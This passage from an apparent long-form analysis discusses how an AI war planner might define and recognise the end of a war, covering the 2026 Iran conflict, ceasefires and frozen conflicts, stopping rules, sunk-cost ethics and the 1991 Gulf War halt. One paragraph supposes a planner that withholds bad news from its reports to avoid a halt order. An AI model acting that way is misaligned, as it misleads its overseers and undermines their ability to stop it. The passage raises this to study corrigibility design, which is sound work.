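These benefits depend on the ability to finish the war. The Allies had the armies to occupy Germany and were prepared to use them. In Iran there is "no military path to regime change", according to the introduction to *Trump’s Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options* (Boot, 2026). The day before Trump's demand, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Arab ministers that regime change was not the goal. If A cannot impose a surrender, demanding one prolongs the fighting without protecting A from a broken promise.

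Surrender also shifts the commitment problem to the loser, which must trust the winner after disarming. Roosevelt's assurance about civilian populations and the American reply about the emperor both eased this problem. Trump promised to help rebuild Iran, but he also wanted a say in choosing its leaders, and its current leaders were the people who would have had to surrender.

Trump may have meant the demand only as an opening bid. The 15-point plan followed within weeks, and Croucher reads the November statement as possible leverage for a deal that Trump would present as Iranian capitulation. A person can drop an opening bid when a good offer arrives, but an AI planner would need to be told that the demand was an opening bid before it could do the same.

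### Two ways to encode it badly

Trump's first definition, an announcement by Iran, sets a condition that only the enemy can satisfy. Like the criterion about enemy tanks pulling back behind a river, it does not depend on enemy losses, so US forces could destroy every target on their list without meeting it. A planner bound by it would have rejected both the April ceasefire and the June memorandum.

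Leavitt's definition has the opposite fault, because one side can declare the condition satisfied whenever it likes. The table applies both definitions to the events of 2026 and counts a claim of victory or of an end to hostilities as the president's determination.

| Date | Event | Has Iran announced its surrender? | Has the president's side declared success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Ceasefire | No | Yes |
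| May 1 | Hostilities "terminated", blockade continues | No | Yes |
| July 8 | Memorandum "over" | No | No |
| November 26 | Victory "at hand" | No | Not yet |

On the last of these dates, Trump told soldiers that victory would be "whatever I want it to be", according to The Times of Israel's *Trump tells US service members victory over Iran is ‘at hand’* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims Victory Over Iran Is 'At Hand'* (2026) notes that he set no military or diplomatic conditions for it.

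The one advantage of a condition of this kind is that it lets a leader stop fighting without the enemy's agreement. The April ceasefire might have been impossible otherwise. But the condition gives the planner nothing to measure, so the planner cannot estimate whether another month of strikes would bring the end closer. Staff who wanted a particular recommendation could get it by entering the president's latest post. The condition also worsens the commitment problem, because Washington can declare that Iran has met it and later reverse that declaration, which leaves Iran with little to gain by complying.

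A designer can avoid both faults by separating the order to stop from the facts that support it. The president should be able to halt the war at any time, and the planner should record this as a decision, without marking any war aim as achieved. Each aim needs its own test, such as the number of working missile launchers, and two analysts with the same intelligence reports should usually reach the same answer. If a test depends on the enemy's consent, the planner also needs an alternative test that its own side can meet without that consent, and a level of losses at which it must ask the government whether to keep pursuing the aim. If American planners in August 1945 had stored "Japan can no longer wage war" as the aim and "unconditional surrender" as one way to reach it, Japan's request about the emperor would have counted as an offer to evaluate.

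## Ceasefires, armistices and frozen conflicts as places to stop

A government can stop a war and leave the underlying dispute unresolved for decades. Korea has had an armistice since 1953 and still has no peace treaty. An AI planner that represents only war and peace cannot evaluate such a halt or detect when it is about to fail.

### What each kind of halt settles

| | What it settles | What it leaves open |
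|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | When the shooting stops, and sometimes where | Nearly everything else, often including how long the halt lasts |
| Armistice | The line between the armies, their separation, supervision, often prisoners | Who owns the territory and whether the two sides recognise each other |
| Peace treaty | The legal end of the war, usually with borders and claims | Whether both sides will comply |
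| Frozen conflict | Nothing by agreement, though the front line works as a border | The whole political dispute |

A frozen conflict is a condition that can follow a ceasefire or an armistice, so Korea belongs in two rows.

A planner should record the terms of a halt in fighting and ignore its name, because the name is a poor guide to the terms. After the war in Gaza began in 2023, members of the UN Security Council argued over whether to call for a ceasefire, a truce or a humanitarian pause. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a political argument about which word governments would accept. The book covers civil wars and sorts ceasefires by what they contain. A cessation of hostilities is only a promise to stop fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds monitoring or some other check on compliance, and a definitive ceasefire also disarms fighters or merges them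 into one army.

### Why war and peace are too few

Armenia and Azerbaijan stopped fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan, in May 1994. In April 2016 they fought for four days and then returned to the truce. During the 22 years in between, a planner would have stopped monitoring the front if it classified the situation as peace, and would have kept proposing targets if it classified it as war.

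Researchers who forecast deaths in conflict already use more than two states. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, place each country in one of four states every month. The states are peace (no deaths in fighting that month or the month before), escalation (deaths that month but not the month before), war (deaths in both months) and de-escalation (deaths only in the month before), so a country can't pass directly between peace and war. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the model was one of only two in a forecasting competition that beat all four simple benchmarks on all three measures of accuracy.

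Williams, Hermansen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research*, used a model to infer the states of civil conflicts from weekly deaths. They found a non-violent state, a state of stable violence with about 4 deaths a week, and an intensified state with about 239. Intensified violence has a 25 percent chance of lasting another week. They estimate that the weekly chance of moving from stable violence to none is about 3.5 times as high when a ceasefire is in effect. For an average country, their coefficients put that chance at about 0.9 percent without a ceasefire and 3 percent with one, so most ceasefires do not bring calm within a few weeks.

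They also found that violence tends to intensify in the two weeks before a ceasefire. The sides may be fighting for a better position before the line freezes, and heavy fighting may make a halt more attractive. Either way, a planner that extrapolated from death counts would predict a longer war just when a halt was near.

Death counts can also be the same for a quiet month on the Korean border and one in Portugal. A planner needs conflict states that reflect agreements, troop positions and political claims as well as deaths. The table lists one possible set.

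| State | Events that move the conflict out of it | Who may order more fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Open war | An order to halt, a surrender | Commanders, within their standing orders |
| Unsupervised ceasefire | An armistice, an expiry date, repeated violations | Commanders in self-defence; otherwise the office that ordered the halt |
| Supervised armistice | A treaty, the expulsion of inspectors, a banned build-up | The same |
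| Frozen conflict | Revived talks, a shift in power, the loss of an outside protector | The same, after a fresh review of aims |
| Settled peace | A new dispute, a breach of the treaty | The authority that can take the country to war |

The law of war has long treated some armistice breaches as more serious than others. The Hague Regulations of 1907, an international code for war on land, let a side denounce an armistice if the other side seriously violates it, and resume fighting at once in urgent cases. If individuals break the terms on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand punishment and compensation. The UN Charter of 1945 restricts the use of force further. In 1951, when Egypt was stopping ships bound for Israel, the Security Council told it that after two and a half years of armistice neither country could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent.

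An attack ordered by a government can cause the same damage as one by a gunner who fires without orders. The planner may report a violation and estimate who ordered it, but it should not itself be able to change the state of the conflict, because a change to "open war" would make every target available again. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) describes research by Claudia Wiehler on two ceasefires in the southern Philippines, which shows that mistaken or disproportionate retaliation can turn a violation into an escalation.

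### What a truce is worth

A truce with a constant 10 percent risk of collapse each year has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of lasting ten years, but that alone is not a reason to refuse it.

Take again the province from which A can expect 48 a year if it fights now, after the war's damage. Suppose a truce would leave A holding land worth 60 a year. If any collapse comes at the end of a year, the truce lasts on average for 6.5 of the next ten years. If the later war is no worse for A than a war today, the truce brings A over the decade:

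6.5 × 60 + 3.5 × 48 = 558

Fighting now would bring 480. The truce will probably fail, and A should still sign it, because it puts off the damage.

But B may use the pause to rearm. If a later war would leave A with only 20 a year, the truce is worth 6.5 × 60 + 3.5 × 20 = 460, and A should fight on. The break-even point is about 26 a year. With a twenty-year horizon it rises to about 39, because A would live longer with the results of the later war. The horizon can therefore change the recommendation, and officials should choose it openly. They must also value the lives that each year of truce saves, since these figures count only revenue.

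### Why the risk is not constant

A truce may be most fragile at the start, before the armies have separated and the inspectors have arrived. If the risk of collapse is 30 percent in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 3 percent in each year after that, the truce has a 47 percent chance of lasting ten years. Once it has survived the first two years, its chance of lasting the other eight is 78 percent.

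A fall in the average risk of collapse can also be misleading. Suppose half of all truces have a 2 percent risk of collapsing each year and the other half have a 30 percent risk. The average risk is 16 percent in the first year and about 6 percent among truces that have lasted five years, because most of the weak ones have already collapsed. No individual truce has become safer. A planner that relied on this decline in past data might wrongly advise A to sign a weak truce and wait for it to become stronger.

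The terms of a ceasefire seem to affect how long it lasts. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, asks why one ceasefire in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948 failed within three months while the next lasted for years. She studies international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, using hazard analysis to estimate how each factor changes the risk of collapse over time. Stronger agreements went with longer peace, particularly those with demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside states, peacekeepers or joint commissions to handle disputes. This held after she controlled for other influences on the risk of war, including how decisive the victory was, what the war cost and how strong the two sides were. The controls cannot capture private intentions, and governments may sign detailed terms because they already mean to keep the peace. The sample is also only a few dozen ceasefires.

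The largest collection of evidence concerns civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) records 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. The total includes spoken and one-sided declarations as well as detailed written agreements. About 70 percent had no provisions for monitoring or verification. Bara and colleagues report that monitored ceasefires tend to last longer, both between states and within them.

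The results of ceasefires vary widely. In Sudan, a ceasefire in early 2003 began a fairly quiet period that lasted until a full peace agreement in 2005. Syria had more than 130 ceasefires, many of which seem to have changed nothing or made the violence worse. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 43 there in 2016 alone.

In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher compare written civil war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 by their provisions. Definitive ceasefires suspended violence the longest, followed by preliminary ceasefires and then cessations of hostilities. Timing probably explains part of this difference, because definitive ceasefires usually accompany a settlement of the dispute.

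A ceasefire that outsiders force on the two sides may fail even if its terms are good. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that research had focused too much on the strength of agreements and too little on what each side expects from a new war. If a mediator stops the fighting early, one side may still believe that it could win better terms. They found that ceasefires made under outside pressure were more likely to fail, and that those that followed battles with consistent outcomes lasted longer.

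The effect of third-party pressure on a ceasefire depends on the kind of pressure. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001 and compared similar cases with and without pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. One explanation is that a credible threat of force lowers what each side can expect to gain from a new war, while diplomatic pressure changes very little.

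This evidence does not give a precise risk that a particular truce will fail. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, finds no consensus among scholars on what makes peace last. A truce with a 5 percent risk of failing each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, while one with a 15 percent risk has about a 20 percent chance. A planner should show officials that range.

### Korea, Cyprus and Nagorno-Karabakh

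| | Korea since 1953 | Cyprus since 1974 | Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Detailed armistice | No formal ceasefire agreement | Ceasefire with few provisions |
| Separation | Demilitarised zone 4 km wide | Buffer zone about 180 km long | Trenches facing each other |
| Outside forces | US troops and a defence treaty | UN peacekeepers and a large Turkish garrison | A handful of observers until 2020, then Russian peacekeepers |
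| Result | Deadly clashes, no return to full war | Few deaths, no settlement | War in 2020, Azerbaijani takeover in 2023 |

The Korean armistice recommended a political conference, which met in Geneva in 1954 and failed. In 1957 the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the armistice's ban on bringing in new kinds of weapons. In 2010 an explosion sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. The armistice survived all this, probably in large part because of the American commitment to defend the South. A planner that treated every breach as the end of the armistice would have recommended war many times.

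Cyprus had two ceasefires in the summer of 1974. Turkey invaded on July 20, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and agreed to a ceasefire two days later. It then reinforced its bridgehead and attacked again on August 14. The second ceasefire, on August 16, left Turkey with more than a third of the island and has held ever since. The two sides signed no formal ceasefire agreement, so UN peacekeepers recorded where the troops stood and used those positions as the standard for judging violations. In a 2004 referendum on a UN plan to reunite the island, Turkish Cypriots voted in favour and Greek Cypriots voted against. Many people on both sides can live with the unfinished peace easily enough that they no longer see a settlement as urgent.

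By 1994, Armenian forces had won Nagorno-Karabakh and much of the land around it. Azerbaijan never accepted the loss. Oil money later let it outspend Armenia on weapons, and in 2020 it retook most of the land in 44 days, with Turkish support and heavy use of drones. Russia brokered a new truce and sent nearly 2,000 peacekeepers, who did not stop Azerbaijan from seizing the rest in a one-day offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians fled.

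The 1994 truce in Karabakh had lasted 26 years before the full-scale war, so its age suggested a low yearly risk, but the military balance indicated a higher one. This was a slow-moving commitment problem, and a planner that updated only on the truce's age would have missed it. Peacekeepers were present in both Cyprus and Karabakh, which suggests that their effect depends on whether anyone is ready to punish an attack, though three cases are too few to separate this from the effects of geography, alliances and how much was at stake.

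### Letting a war run its course

The strategist Edward Luttwak argues in *Give War a Chance* (1999) that outsiders should usually leave small wars alone. He argues that war brings peace when one side wins or both are exhausted, and that a ceasefire interrupts this process by letting the armies recruit, train and re-equip, which makes the next round worse. He claims that the Arab-Israeli war of 1948 to 1949 might have ended within weeks if the Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires, and he gives the wars in Croatia and Bosnia as further examples. In his view, an armistice without a peace settlement protects the weaker side from the consequences of refusing to make concessions, so neither side has enough reason to settle.

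Cyprus in July 1974 and Karabakh after 1994 fit Luttwak's account of rearmament. Bosnia fits less well. Luttwak wrote that the 1995 Dayton accords had only suspended combat between three armed camps, but the country, though still divided, has not gone back to war. He also conceded later that the wars in Chechnya, Sudan, Kashmir, Sri Lanka and Angola had dragged on for decades without bringing peace. His answer was that war ends itself only by using up the resources needed to fight it. This makes the theory hard to test, because any war that continues can be said not to have destroyed enough yet.

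Supporters of early truces can point to the lives saved and to how the two sides can use the time. In their book on civil wars, Clayton and colleagues explain that a side can use a ceasefire to show that it wants peace and that its troops obey orders. Many observers saw the Taliban's short truce of February 2020 this way. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front agreed on a ceasefire very early, and their talks were slow but eventually succeeded. Colombia's government and the FARC rebels agreed to a two-sided ceasefire only after they had settled the main issues. Clayton and colleagues also accept much of Luttwak's mechanism. A pause can relieve the pressure to compromise, and a truce that collapses can leave more distrust than no truce at all.

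Which view applies may depend on the kind of dispute. Bara and colleagues cite a finding by Kolby Hanson that long truces without a settlement occurred in more than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989, but rarely in wars over who controls the central government. Armies fighting over territory can stop along a line on a map, which doesn't work when both sides want to hold the capital.

On Luttwak's view, a planner should by default refuse any halt that comes without a settlement, while the opposing view is that it should accept by default and decide what to do next mainly from how the other side behaves during the truce. Luttwak's advice, however, is for outsiders who interrupt other people's wars. A planner that works for one belligerent can assess which side would gain more strength from the pause and whether its own side could respond in time.

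That favours accepting a halt by default when inspectors can see a build-up and A could still counter it, because A can resume the war later but cannot reverse the deaths that continued fighting would cause. If B would recover faster and A could do nothing about it, the planner should ask for better terms before it recommends a halt. A must be able to respond to a build-up as well as see it. In the summer of 1974, Turkish troops landed in Cyprus in plain view during the ceasefire, and the Greek Cypriots could not stop them.

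## Fighting on for marginal gains

A government that could stop today may still want to fight for another month, because capturing one more town could bring better terms. The stopping rule allows that month only if the expected gain outweighs the losses from fighting it.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose B offers A 60 today and A loses 3 in each month of fighting. The first month would raise B's offer by 8, the second by 4, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1.

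| Month | B's offer at the end | Gain | Cost | Net result of the month | Total since today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 8 | 3 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | 72 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +6 |
| 3 | 74 | 2 | 3 | −1 | +5 |
| 4 | 75 | 1 | 3 | −2 | +3 |

A should sign after the second month, while B's offer is still rising. Governments sometimes stop when they are ahead, as the United States did in 1991 after a hundred hours of ground war against Iraq. A planner with the same forecasts but no cost term never stops, because every gain is above zero. If the gains keep halving, B's offer never passes 76. After a year of fighting, A would have gained just under 16 and lost 36.

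Looking one month ahead works only when the gains shrink steadily. Suppose a siege would bring side A a gain of 2 in each of the first two months and 8 in the third, when the city falls. A planner that looked one month ahead would stop at once, though the whole siege gains 12 for a cost of 9. The planner should therefore compare campaigns of different lengths. But a general who wants to keep fighting can then always promise a large gain in the month after next.

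The answer also depends on whose losses A counts. If the monthly loss of 3 covers only A's soldiers and money, and A's government would put the harm to civilians at another 2, the total is 5 and A should stop after the first month.

Some gains may be too small to kill for. *War Exit* (Fabre, 2014) argues that a country fighting a just war it can no longer fully win may fight on for a partial success only if the remaining gains would themselves have justified going to war. An army that can still recover 90 percent of an invaded country may continue, but one that can add only a sliver of land should normally stop. A planner would have to apply this test to everything its side can still expect to gain, taken together, because almost any campaign would fail if the planner judged each month's few villages separately.

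### Forecasts that are too hopeful

The gain in the stopping rule is a forecast, and errors in it can keep a war going. A planner that doubles every forecast expects gains of 16, 8, 4 and 2, so it fights a third month and loses 1. A constant error can be worse. A planner that adds 3 to every forecast always expects a gain above 3, so it never stops.

A planner whose forecast errors average zero can still overestimate the plan it picks from many. Suppose it drafts ten plans for next month, each truly worth 2, and each forecast is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one plan will look worth 4, more than the month's cost of 3. With two plans, the chance would be 75 percent. Software that produces options in seconds could make this error much more common, unless its designers lower the forecast for whichever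 plan ranks highest.

Staff could correct such errors if they could measure progress, but Tuck points out that committing more resources to a war does not reliably produce better results. Money spent and troops deployed are therefore poor measures. Captured ground can also be misleading. Germany's victories over the Soviet Union in June and July 1941 may have been its first steps towards defeat. In irregular wars, the possible measures range from insurgents killed to children in school, and they can conflict.

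Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that machines can make up for this. He writes about the decision to go to war, but the stopping rule needs a similar forecast. A machine can count troops and equipment, but will, morale and luck are hard to measure, and a planner that leaves them out may make wrong forecasts with high confidence. His historical example is Vietnam, where American officials relied on enemy body counts and underestimated how long North Vietnam would hold out. He adds that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, so data from other wars may be of little use.

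These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for the chance of victory, but weaker reasons to prefer human forecasts. Renic himself calls the human record dismal and accepts that software free of grievance and groupthink might reject some hopeless wars. Monthly forecasts also have an advantage over a prewar forecast, because staff can compare each one with what happened. That comparison is hard here because the planner is forecasting the terms B would accept, and A learns those only when B makes or answers an offer. Staff may be tempted to check the planner against captured territory instead, which may have little effect on B's terms.

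### Prolonging a war without valuing it

A planner can prolong a war without preferring war, because its objective may have no end point. If officials ask it to make the border as secure as possible, there is always a little more security to gain. Another month of bombing might raise the chance of a quiet year from 97 to 98 percent, and the next month to 98.5.

The planner may also lose nothing by delaying. Suppose it scores only the final terms, B's offer of 60 will stay open, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that B will raise it by 1. Waiting then always has a higher expected score than signing. When B offers 61, the planner waits for 62. A planner that scores only a win has even less reason to sign.

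Success can move the target as well. Suppose A wants 20 kilometres between its forces and B's guns. It captures the land and builds supply depots there, and now the depots need 20 kilometres of protection. The planner keeps pushing the front forward under the same instruction.

Rodin (2011), in *Ending War*, notes that once a war begins, a government also fights to avoid the harms of losing it, such as lost prestige and greater vulnerability to attack. This new aim can outweigh the original ones. Rodin argues that a government should therefore go to war only if its original aims are worth more than the expected costs of the war and of a possible defeat combined. An AI planner could follow the same principle by working from a list of aims fixed at the start, with any addition requiring approval from officials. Officials might approve additions easily in the middle of a war, but each one would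 still need an explicit request.

### Ways to make a planner stop

The simplest way to discourage needless delay is to penalize the planner for each month of fighting. With a penalty of 3 per month, it will stop after the second month in the table. With a penalty of 1, it would fight a third month, so the penalty has to be roughly right. Penalizing only time also favors faster operations. At 3 per month, a one-month assault on a city would incur a penalty of 3 and a three-month siege 9, even if the assault killed far more civilians. Officials therefore need to set a separate penalty for deaths, which they may be reluctant to do in writing.

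They could instead set a target that is good enough and have the planner stop when it gets there, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. With a target of 70, A would sign at 72. With a target of 65, it would sign at 68 and miss a month that was worth fighting. With a target of 80, it would fight forever, because B's offer never passes 76. A target also doesn't limit the means, so a reckless plan that reaches 70 satisfies it as well as a careful one. If the planner must also be 99 percent sure that it has reached the target, it may keep fighting just to become more certain.

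Quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard the planner searches. A quantilizer starts from a range of plans that people might draft, ranks them by its objective, and picks at random from the top portion, such as the top tenth. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 contains a disaster that the objective does not account for. A planner that always takes the top-scoring plan might choose that one every time, while a quantilizer that uses the top tenth would choose a disastrous plan at most 1 time in 100.

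That protection depends on the human plans being mostly safe, and it does little to end a war that people would also prolong. If 5 percent of the staff's plans involve signing a settlement and the objective ranks them all at the bottom, the quantilizer will never pick one. The protection also weakens with each choice. Over two monthly choices, a particular harmful sequence of plans could become 100 times as likely as if staff plans were picked at random.

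A halt order leaves the decision to a person, but the planner may score higher by preventing the order. If it scores a continued campaign at 4 and a halted one at 0, it could raise its score by leaving bad news out of its reports. Designers could credit a halted planner with the 4 it expected, so that the order doesn't affect its score. This would remove the incentive to resist, but the planner would also have no incentive to keep the channel for the order working or to report the facts that would lead an official to use it.

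The official may fail to act anyway. Renic warns that working with AI can strengthen action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. He cites a press report that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. A government could counter this by requiring a new signature for each month of fighting, so that the war would stop if nobody acted, though signing might become routine after a few months.

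A halt order must also state how the forces should stop. *Ending Wars* (Moellendorf, 2015) argues that when a war ought to end, the government should end it as quickly as is reasonable, but may need some delay to prevent grave abuses during the withdrawal. A planner that just stopped issuing plans could leave civilians exposed to those abuses.

Once officials have set a time or casualty budget, such as two months or 1,000 deaths, a planner can easily check it without a forecast. But an enemy that learns of a time limit can wait it out, and a planner may treat the budget as an allowance to use up. Moellendorf imagines a war that is half over, with only 20 percent of the killing that its aim could justify. If the second half is expected to be no harder than the first, an army that used the remaining 80 percent would stay within its budget but kill many people unnecessarily.

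The other danger is that the budget runs out just before success. Whether A should then stop depends on whether its past losses should count.

### Whether past losses should count

Suppose a war aim is worth 12 to A, and A expected to achieve it with losses of 10. A has now lost the 10 without achieving it, but its planner forecasts that losing another 10 will secure the aim. If A stops, its net loss is 10. If it continues and succeeds, it will have lost 20 and gained 12, a net loss of 8. Counting only future losses and gains, A should continue. If the second attempt fails, the same reasoning supports a third, and so on.

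A fixed budget of 12 would rule out the second attempt. It would also rule out one that needed only 3, even though success would then cut A's total loss from 10 to 1.

Economists call money that is already gone a sunk cost and advise people to ignore it. Philosophers disagree about whether this advice applies when the losses are innocent people's lives. The dispute concerns proportionality, the requirement that a war do enough good to justify its harm.

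McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, defends considering only future harms when deciding whether to fight on. He imagines a just aim that could justify killing at most 1,000 civilians as a side effect. The army has killed 1,000 without achieving it, and reliable evidence shows that it could succeed with 500 more civilian deaths. McMahan thinks the army is permitted to continue. If it withdrew and another country then fought for the same aim, that country could surely kill 500 civilians without exceeding the limit. McMahan sees no moral difference between this and the first army killing 500 more.

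McMahan also compares the war to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Assume that she may kill at most two people to save the five. The switch malfunctions and kills two people nearby, but she repairs it in time to try again. Her choice is now between one death and five, as it was at the start, so he thinks she may pull the switch.

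Moellendorf describes the choice differently. In his version, the limit is three deaths and the malfunction kills three. The bystander can stop, having killed three and let five die, or try again and end up having killed four and saved five. Four is over the limit, so she should not try again. He concludes that the case gives no compelling reason to leave the earlier deaths out of the count. McMahan's example of the second country is harder to answer this way. If the limit applies to the aim, the first army's killings would bar an innocent country from a war it could otherwise justify. If the limit applies to each army separately, the first country could avoid it by asking an ally to finish the war.

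Moellendorf's main objection to looking only forward is that it sets no limit on the total killing for a limited good. It also implies that critics who condemned the war in Afghanistan for its cumulative toll were making a conceptual mistake, which he finds hard to accept. Fabre puts the objection in terms of the people at risk. In her example, winning a war could justify up to 15,000 deaths, but 10,000 people have already died and victory would take another 8,000. The original limit protected everyone beyond the first 15,000. If the government ignores past deaths, 3,000 people lose that protection because the war has gone badly.

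McMahan replies that a government whose forecasts keep proving wrong is almost certainly incompetent or biased. Each failure should therefore reduce trust in the next forecast, and continuing would soon become disproportionate. He accepts that past failures do not matter when the odds really are good. He imagines a government that can spend a penny for a 99.99 percent chance of saving a life, and thinks it may spend another penny even after ten billion unlucky failures have cost it $100 million.

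Rodin is drawn to both positions. In his example the limit is 1,000 deaths, 500 people have died, and success would take another 700. Ignoring the 500 would allow failing wars to continue almost without limit, but stopping would mean that they had died for nothing. Rodin suggests that it can be right to continue a war that is unjust as a whole. He compares this to a squatter who accidentally starts a fire in a house he has no right to be in, but who should stay and put the fire out. Rodin's later article *The War Trap* (2015) calls the problem a "sunk-cost dilemma". Moellendorf denies that such cases are true dilemmas, because if someone must continue an action, it is hard to see how continuing can be wrong.

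### Counting past losses in part

Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, proposes a middle position in which past deaths weaken the case for another attempt but never remove it. Part of the reason to save people is that their survival is good, and failed attempts do not change this. Another part is what others owe them out of respect and fairness. Lazar argues that this second part shrinks as strangers die trying to save them. If three people have already died trying to save one group, and an identical group has had no help, he thinks a rescuer who can help only one group has more reason to choose the second.

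Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts the competing views into one formula:

remaining budget = original budget − (losses so far × weight)

Past losses count in full at a weight of 100 percent and not at all at zero. A negative weight means that past losses justify further ones. The table applies the formula to A's budget of 12. A may make another attempt if at least 10 is left.

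| Weight on past losses | Left after losing 10 | Left after losing 20 | Left after losing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −20% | 14 | 16 | 18 |

At a weight of 10 percent, A may try a second and a third time but not a fourth. With any positive weight, the war must eventually end, so officials who dislike both endless attempts and a rigid budget can choose from many weights in between. The formula is harsher than Lazar's view in that its budget can fall to zero, whereas Lazar would always allow a small risk for a large benefit.

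The negative weight reflects a common feeling that a government should finish a war so that its soldiers did not die in vain. McMahan partly agrees, because he thinks victory in a just war can partly redeem the deaths of those who fought for it. But he gives this redemption little or no weight against the lives of innocent people, and thinks it would be wrong to make surviving soldiers run serious risks for it. Fabre rejects the idea altogether. She argues that if redemption could justify killing by itself, it would open the way to killing as punishment, and if it needs the original cause as well, that cause alone provides the justification. For a planner, a negative weight would be dangerous even if McMahan were right, because every failed attack would increase the losses the planner would accept in the next one.

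### What a failure shows about the next forecast

Past losses always matter as evidence about the forecasts. A would lose 10 in its second attempt at an aim worth 12, so without counting past losses, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 83 percent.

Suppose A begins the war 90 percent sure that its forecasting method is sound. If it is sound, each attempt has a 95 percent chance of success, and if not, 20 percent. The overall chance is 87.5 percent, enough to begin. After one failure, the chance that the method is sound falls to 36 percent:

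(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36

A second attempt then has only a 47 percent chance of success, so its expected gain is 5.6, against a loss of 10. A should stop, even though it gives its past losses no moral weight.

This supports McMahan's reply about endless wars and Uzan's similar argument that the real danger is overestimating the chance of success. Uzan adds that long runs of failure are unlikely when each attempt has a good chance. In his example, each attempt to repel an invasion kills 10,000 enemy soldiers and has an even chance of ending the war. He gives the expected toll as 15,000, but his probabilities imply 20,000. If the chance of success were really 10 percent, the expected toll would be 100,000. As he says, a government that knew this would have good reason not to start.

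A government will usually have an explanation for its failure, such as bad weather, and sometimes the explanation will be true. Rodin would demand much stronger evidence for a revised forecast than for the original one. Uzan would have decision-makers find out why they were wrong before considering what to do next. An AI planner should do both, and an office other than the one that runs the planner should judge the explanation, because the same fault could affect both the forecast and the explanation.

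Evaluators can test whether a language model used as a planner handles past losses properly by varying only the number of people who have already died, while keeping the aim, odds and future losses the same. If officials have given past deaths zero weight and the odds are known, the model's recommendation should stay the same. In a second set of cases, the deaths would result from the model's own failed forecasts, and the correct response would be to change its recommendation. A model that has learned the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs might pass the first test and fail the second.

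## The 1991 Gulf War ceasefire after one hundred hours

In the Gulf War of 1991, the winning side had to decide whether another day of fighting was worthwhile, and much of what it knew at the time is documented. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991, attacked on the ground at 4 a.m. on February 24, and halted at 8 a.m. on February 28, 100 hours later. Much of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped force, escaped.

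### The written aims

UN Security Council Resolution 660 demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Resolution 678 authorised member states to use force to achieve this and restore peace and security in the area. President George H. W. Bush set out the American war aims on January 15, 1991, in *National Security Directive 54*, which stayed secret until 1997.

The directive gives the war four purposes: the complete and unconditional withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait, the return of Kuwait's legitimate government, the protection of American citizens abroad, and the security and stability of the Persian Gulf. A separate list of missions includes eliminating the Republican Guard "as an effective fighting force". Under the termination condition in the last paragraph, operations would end only when the president determined that the coalition had achieved the four purposes.

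The condition does not mention the Republican Guard, so a planner that followed the directive literally could recommend a halt with the Guard intact, as long as the president considered the Gulf secure. But a Guard that could invade Kuwait again might make the Gulf insecure, so the fourth purpose could still require destroying it. Scouts and satellites could show whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, but the president had to judge whether the region was stable. The White House's definition of an Iranian surrender in 2026 also depended on the president's judgement.

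Another clause made replacing Iraq's leadership "an explicit objective of the United States" if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, but Bush never ordered his forces to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A planner that had stored this clause as a rule would have made a more serious error, adding regime change to its aims while the president was preparing to stop the war.

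### The battlefield on February 27

By the evening of February 27, coalition troops had retaken Kuwait City and its airport. About 50 miles west of Basra, in southern Iraq, the US Army's VII Corps was fighting the Republican Guard in what the Los Angeles Times' *The Day in the Gulf* called the largest American tank battle since the Second World War. That night, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that the coalition had just rejected another Iraqi appeal for a ceasefire.

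The Guard had entered the ground war in fair condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape* (2003), coalition planners judged that 38 days of bombing had left its three armoured divisions at 54 to 77 percent of prewar strength and its three infantry divisions at 83 to 100 percent. Coalition leaders then lost track of these divisions and came to believe they had crossed north of the Euphrates, although five of the six were still crowded into about 1,700 square miles south of the river, with crossings open behind them.

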